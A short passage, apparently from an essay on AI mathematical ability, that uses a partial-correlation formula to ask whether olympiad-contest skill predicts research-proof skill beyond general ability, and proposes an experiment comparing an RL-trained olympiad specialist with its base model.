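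(r_CR − r_CG × r_RG) / √((1 − r_CG²)(1 − r_RG²)),

where C, R and G stand for contest, research and general ability. With a contest–research correlation of 0.81 it is zero. If the correlation were 0.95, it would be (0.95 − 0.81)/0.19 ≈ 0.74, which would point to a connection beyond general ability. The contest would have to be hard enough to separate the models.

An experiment would be more convincing than a correlation, and NVIDIA's open release already contains most of what is needed for one. Both of its olympiad specialists started from the same general model, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did better than that model on olympiad-style proofs. Researchers could give this specialist and the general model a new set of lemmas like First Proof's, with the same software and computing budget. If the specialist proved more of the lemmas, contest training would have improved research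 skill directly. If it did no better, the general improvement in models would be the likelier explanation for the results of 2026.
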